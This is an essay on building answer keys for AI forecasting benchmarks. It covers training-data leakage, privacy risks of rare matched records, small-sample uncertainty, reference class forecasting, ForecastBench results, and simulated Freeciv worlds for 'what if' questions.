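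Renda and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a test measures memory instead of reasoning if the exact answer is in the training data. They used random combinations of features, for which figures are unlikely to have appeared in print, but expected a good model to estimate the figures from related facts. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates made from five records of the group in question. Updating a model's estimate with a few records was still usually more accurate than using the records alone.

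Newer models have done better on some subjects. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models from late 2025 for 400 similar unpublished figures. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% to 21% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the true rate is 20%, a 23% error is 4.6 points, not much more than the 4-point standard error of a key based on 100 records. On one US health survey, though, the models' median estimate was 18% when the median true figure was 40%. The models were also overconfident, with 95% intervals that contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

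*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) provides evidence that such knowledge is more than memorised rows. Zou and Liu asked models how strongly each feature affects an outcome, then used the answers as a starting point for a statistical model with few records. Of the four main datasets, the answers helped most clearly on New York housing data from after the model's cutoff, where they reduced the error by 5.8%. When they replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature 1", Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same neutral answer for every feature. Hiding the names prevents a model from recognising a dataset, but it also prevents the model from using the knowledge that a test of judgment needs.

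Whether a known rate counts as leakage therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. Knowing general rates is part of estimating probabilities for people, but if the test is meant to measure how well a model combines evidence, an exact published answer lets the model respond without combining any. A designer can separate the two skills by also scoring the nearest published rate as if it were a model's answer. If the correct answer is 20% and the published rate is 15%, the published rate has a squared error of 0.0025. A model that answers 18% has a squared error of 0.0004, which is 84% lower, while a model that answers 15% does no better than the published rate. The comparison should cover the whole test, because the published rate will happen to be right for some scenarios.

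### Rare cases and privacy

Unpublished records are less likely to leak to a model, but using them can expose the people they describe. An invented scenario may match a real person by accident, and if its combination of features is rare, that person may be the only match.

A regional health registry might cover 200,000 adults, half of them women. If about 2,000 of the women are 58, 40 of those live in one small town, and one of the 40 uses a wheelchair, a scenario with all four details would match only her. Its key would be 0% or 100%, and any neighbour who read it would learn whether she has diabetes.

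Leaving the town out of the match and widening the age band to 55–64 would give a group of about 500 women. If 150 of them have diabetes, the answer key is 30%. But suppose diabetes is 4 percentage points more common in that town than in the region, and the wider age band raises the rate by 1.2 points. The right answer for the original text is then 30 + 4 − 1.2 = 32.8%, so protecting the woman has added a matching error of 2.8 points. Making the text equally vague removes the error, as it does with coarse age bins.

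The minimum of 100 records that Yamin and colleagues used to limit noise also helps protect privacy, but a large group isn't always enough. If one key comes from these 500 women and another from the same group without the woman in the small town, anyone who sees both counts can subtract them. A drop from 150 cases to 149 shows that she has diabetes. The designer should therefore check all the published figures together and avoid pairs of groups that differ by only a few people.

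### Defences and their costs

**Newer records** help because a model can't have memorised outcomes that didn't exist when its training ended. Paleka and colleagues and *OracleProto* (2026) both warn that a model's stated cutoff is an unreliable guide to that date. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess based on earlier reports about the plans. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, provided that the model has no search tool and nobody has updated its instructions since. Using newer records can mean a long wait, since a two-year outcome takes two years to observe. It also does little to stop a model from answering from known rates, because last year's diabetes rate is usually close to this year's.

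**Unpublished combinations.** A model is unlikely to have read the exact rate for an unusual combination of features, but the designer needs individual records to calculate it, and fewer records will match. If the dataset is public and the model can download files and run code, it may be able to calculate the answer as easily as the designer.

**A private test set** keeps the questions and key offline, so later models can't train on them and search tools can't find them. But outsiders can't check the key for errors like those in the published medical keys. The company that runs the model also receives every question, and a model with web access may send parts of them to a search engine. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the scenarios with their full calculations and keep the rest private. If later models do much better on the published part than on the private part,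 the published answers have probably leaked.

The designer should run the test with and without tools and save the model's searches. Whether search raises or lowers scores, the difference alone doesn't show whether answers leaked. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search made estimates less accurate overall and increased Gemini 3 Pro's median error by 77%. If the test needs a search tool, a fixed collection of saved pages is safer than a date filter, though it takes work to assemble and limits the model to those pages.

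**Altered cases.** For a test with right and wrong answers, the designer can change details that shouldn't matter and see whether accuracy falls, as Bordt and colleagues did. Detecting a fall from 80% to 74% at two standard errors takes about 390 cases in each version, or fewer if most answers stay the same between versions. For a matched frequency, changing a detail that should matter reveals more. If the 58-year-old's scenario and its key of 20% have been online for a year, the designer could add that one of her parents has diabetes, which raises the correct answer to 34% in the earlier example. A model that still answers 20% may be repeating the old key, or it may not have learned that diabetes runs in families. Testing it on new scenarios that mention a diabetic parent would help distinguish these explanations.

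No combination of these defences blocks every route by which the answer can reach the model, so *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, recommends listing the routes that remain open. For the 58-year-old, the list would include the published diabetes rates and, if the model has web access, the survey itself.

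## Forecasting questions with few comparable past cases

The answer key for the 58-year-old woman came from 400 similar women. Designers also write scenarios about diplomatic crises, product launches and policy changes, for which they may find only a dozen loose parallels in the historical record. Suppose an invented country starts filling a dam on a river it shares with a neighbour. The neighbour expels the country's ambassador and moves troops to the border. The forecasting question is how likely the two armies are to exchange fire within six months. The designer finds 12 roughly similar disputes, three of which led to shooting, so the matched frequency is 25%.

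### What three cases out of twelve can show

Chance alone could make that figure badly wrong. A common measure of the uncertainty in a small sample is the Wilson interval, after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If the event occurred in a share p of n cases, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three cases out of 12 give 31% ± 22 points, or roughly 9% to 53%. The simpler method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, breaks down with so few cases. If none of the 12 disputes had led to shooting, it would give an interval of exactly 0%, as if fighting were impossible, whereas the Wilson interval would be 0–24%.

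The formula assumes that the 12 disputes are a random sample of disputes like the invented one, which is unlikely. Historians write more about crises that led to fighting, so the search may have missed disputes that faded away. Some of the 12 may also not be comparable. If a critic rejects two of the three violent disputes because those countries were already fighting over something else, the key falls to 1 in 10, with an interval of 2–40%. If the critic rejects two peaceful disputes instead, the key rises to 3 in 10, with an interval of 11–60%. A designer who can't decide which disputes to exclude can only place the answer between 2% and 60%.

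As before, a key can rank two forecasts only if the midpoint between them lies outside its range:

| Two forecasts | Midpoint | Range of 9–53% | Range of 2–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 22.5% | No ranking | No ranking |
| 10% and 80% | 45% | No ranking | No ranking |
| 2% and 12% | 7% | 12% is better | No ranking |
| 25% and 90% | 57.5% | 25% is better | No ranking |
| 40% and 95% | 67.5% | 40% is better | 40% is better |

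Even with the narrower range, we can't tell whether a forecaster who gives fighting a 10% chance is closer to the truth than one who gives it an 80% chance.

A test with many scenarios could average out some of this noise. Suppose the true rate is 20% and two models answer 20% and 25%. With a single unbiased key based on 12 cases, the wrong model would rank first 44% of the time. About 85 such keys would be enough to rank the models correctly, whereas 10 would be enough if each were based on 100 records. The 85 scenarios would need about 1,000 past cases, a separate dozen for each, because keys based on the same famous crises would share their errors.

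### How well past parallels predict

Psychologists and planners have good evidence that looking at similar cases improves forecasts. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat a decision as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. This "inside view" bases predictions on plans and scenarios, which makes the predictions too optimistic. The "outside view" starts from what happened in comparable cases.

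*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a well-known example from Kahneman. He was part of a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The similar teams' record predicted the time far better than the team's own plan did. But this one outcome is almost no evidence of whether 40% was the right risk of giving up, since a team would usually finish whether its true risk was 10% or 40%.

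Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which the UK adopted for estimating the costs of large transport projects. A planner finds a class of similar finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and places the new project in that distribution. The original classes contained 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. Half of the rail projects exceeded their estimates by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. For a second tram line in Edinburgh, the promoter added a 25% allowance to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup calculated from the rail figures that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance.

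With 46 projects, the 80% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true chance that £400 million would be enough might have been anywhere from about 68% to 92%. The final cost of one tram line could not show where in that range the true chance lay.

Reference class forecasting seems to have worked across many projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 major projects and found that the average UK overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method became compulsory. This tests only average accuracy, since raising every budget by 31% would have produced the same fall even if planners had become no better at telling which projects would overrun. The 38% figure also came from an earlier Treasury review, because the government no longer held the original records.

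Park's second comparison is closer to a test of calibration. UK projects stayed within budget 12% more often than planned, while US projects, which did not use the method, did so 17% less often than planned. The UK result is good for a treasury, but the same gap in an answer key would be an error on the side of caution.

Critics of reference class forecasting also have trouble drawing conclusions from single cases. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* follows a Danish rail-signalling project, budgeted at 23.6 billion kroner, that missed its objectives despite using the method. The article attributes this to the people and organisations involved in an estimate, who it argues always bias it. That may be true, but a method that leaves a 20% risk of overrunning should produce such failures in one project out of five.

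Transport planners also have far more past cases than a designer writing about a dam dispute. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* draws on 2,522 projects. With a smaller collection, it may be worth using only the most similar cases, even though that leaves fewer of them. *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, tested this on 52 real projects. Matching on one property, such as industry or size, improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points and cost forecasts by 1.1. Matching on five properties raised the gains to 6.9 and 3.8, and adding a sixth reduced them slightly. Even if each property had only two values, five would split 52 projects into 32 groups, with fewer than two projects in each on average. Groups that small can improve an average forecast, but they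 contain too few cases to estimate a probability.

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) is the study closest to the dam dispute. Experts predicted what people had decided in eight conflicts. In one condition, they listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the target conflict. An administrator then used a fixed method to derive a forecast from their answers. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were right.

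The 14-point gain is about what predicting one more of the eight conflicts correctly would add. The 60% may also be partly due to the experts already knowing more than the others. Green and Armstrong scored whether a forecast named the right decision, so their results don't show whether violence occurs 25% of the time when three of 12 parallels were violent.

Their experts rated similarity, and a designer could use such ratings as weights instead of counting every case equally. Suppose one person rates the three violent disputes 8, 6 and 6 out of 10, and gives the nine peaceful ones ratings that add up to 30. The weighted key is 20/50 = 40%, up from 25% with equal weights, and the change depends entirely on that person's ratings.

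Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that similarity weighting can work well where there are enough outcomes to check it. In forecasts of film revenue, a method that combined a reference class with similarity weights did better than regression models. They also studied private-equity investors and found that a reference class did better than a few analogies the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise, in which a private-equity group expected a return of about 50% on an investment, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The group's forecast was therefore inconsistent with its own comparisons, but only the investment's eventual return could show which was more accurate. The film study, by contrast, tested average accuracy by comparing forecasts with actual revenue.

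Few people use even the comparable cases they have. A studio head told McKinsey that he usually forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two. More effort can turn up more cases. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, took little more than 36 hours to assemble 53 counterinsurgency conflicts resembling the war in Iraq. If 13 of the 53 had ended in a particular way, the Wilson interval would be 15–38%, which is much narrower than 9–53% but still too wide to rank most pairs of forecasts.

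For product launches, the harder problem may be deciding which past cases to count. In the 1970s the record company EMI launched a medical scanner and eventually left the market after losing money to more experienced rivals. McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class would have helped. But EMI could have compared itself with makers of new medical devices, companies entering unfamiliar industries or firms that were first to sell an invention. These groups may have very different success rates.

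All these methods only have to beat the forecasts people would otherwise make, but an answer key has to be more accurate than the models it is used to rank. Structured analogies could improve greatly on an expert's guess and still be a poor answer key for testing a strong model.

### Asking about the real future

A designer does not need a matched frequency if the questions are about real events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such questions. It takes some from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others from regularly updated data, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. New questions come out every two weeks. Questions generated from data ask for separate forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In the original design, market questions that were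 still open were scored provisionally against the crowd's latest forecast, which the real outcome later replaced.

Leading AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first and found that systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data.

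The benchmark scores forecasters on an index where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that on market questions, Cassi scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6. The gap is about 0.005 in Brier score. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, far too few to establish a difference that small.

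Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A separate contest on Metaculus was also nearly level. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

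Dominus found that forecasters could score 70.9 on the market questions by simply submitting the price they are shown, which is the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. A designer who shows a model any reference figure should therefore score that figure as if it were another model's answer, as with published rates.

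Testing a model on real future questions is slower than scoring it against matched frequencies, but much more realistic. A new system can enter ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, while a designer with suitable records can score a model the same day. With future questions, nobody has to decide which past disputes resemble the present one, and the answer can't leak because it doesn't exist when the model responds. A backtest would be quicker, but would bring back the problem of hindsight.

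Each answer is what actually happened rather than how likely it was, so the test needs many questions to rank good forecasters. The designer also gives up control over the subject, because a question about two countries close to fighting over a dam needs a real pair in that position.

### Replaying an invented world

Real events also can't show what would have followed from a different choice. Suppose the designer wants to know whether sending a mediator would make shooting less likely. Comparing past disputes with and without mediators could mislead, because mediators may go to the most dangerous disputes.

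A correct conditional forecast ("if the Democrats win, how likely is a bad economy?") can differ from a correct causal one ("would their winning make the economy worse?"). Alexander (2026) explains why in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, the economy will tend to be bad after Democratic victories even if the party does it no harm. Alexander reports that AI models from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that the Forecasting Research Institute uses a computer game to study the difference between conditional and causal forecasts.

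ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark published by Lee and colleagues in June 2026, uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, money, armies and history. It then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The software plays the rest of the game to produce the correct answers. Eleven games produced 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions with numerical answers.

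For a "what if" question, the designers copy the saved game, change one thing and continue from there. They tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They tell the forecaster about the change and score the forecast against what happened in the altered game. Tests based on real history normally can't do this.

The nine models in the main comparison, all since superseded, could read the reports almost perfectly but struggled to predict what came next. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The average across the models was 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270, so they did worse than a constant 50% on the most distant questions. They were also poor at judging extremes. In a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, treasuries late in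 the game fell below a model's stated 10th percentile about half the time, instead of the expected tenth.

The "what if" results are preliminary. Lee and colleagues report that all nine models showed an average gain of 0.013 to 0.062 on both changes. They also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was reacting only to the word "if". Conditional wording without a real change barely affected its Brier score, which was 0.165 instead of 0.169, but the real switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. The model was evidently reacting to the change itself, though a score of 0.360 is little evidence that it understood the consequences.

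A simulation can also remove most of the uncertainty that makes the dam dispute's answer key unreliable. In the June version, each answer was still the outcome of a single continuation of the game. If the game is instead rerun 1,000 times from exactly the situation the forecaster read about, the standard error at a true rate of 25% is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for 12 past cases.

Freeciv is less realistic, though, because its civilisations follow programmed rules and can't surprise an opponent as a real government might. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's data questions was 0.43, so models that do well in one tend to do better in the other, but with many exceptions. A small trial with ten people gave little basis for comparison, because their combined forecasts were hardly better than spreading the probability evenly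 over the possible answers.

Matched frequencies concern real people and events, which gives them an advantage over Freeciv where good records exist. The game is as fast as matching and can supply as many rare disasters as the designer wants. If the designer generates the outcomes after a model is trained, they can't be in its training data. But Freeciv's code is public, and a model with the right tools might run the game to find the outcomes. The designer should therefore keep the saved position and random numbers private, and test the model without access to the simulator.

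### Which source to use

The number of records needed depends on how close the models' answers are, so the limits of 30 and 100 in this table are rules of thumb. They also apply only if the records match the scenario.

| Type of question | Comparable records | Recommended source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a common outcome is, such as diabetes or default | 100 or more | Matched frequency |
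| How likely a less common kind of case is to end a certain way | 30 to 99 | Matched frequency with its interval, in a test with many items that use separate records |
| How an invented one-off event will end, such as the dam dispute | Fewer than 30, or only loose parallels | Replace it with a real future question; if it has to stay, use an expert panel's range to catch gross errors |
| How a real event will end, if the answer will be known soon enough | Any number | Realised outcomes, over many questions |
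| What a different choice would change in the real world | 100 or more for each choice, with the choice made at random | Separate matched frequencies for each choice |
| Whether a model can predict the effects of a change at all | None needed | A simulated world, rerun with and without the change |
| What somebody should do | Enough to estimate the effects of each option | Matched frequencies plus harms stated in the scenario, or a panel if the test is about weighing the harms |
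| Whether a model combines evidence correctly | None needed | A constructed world with known rules, such as ProbabilityBench |
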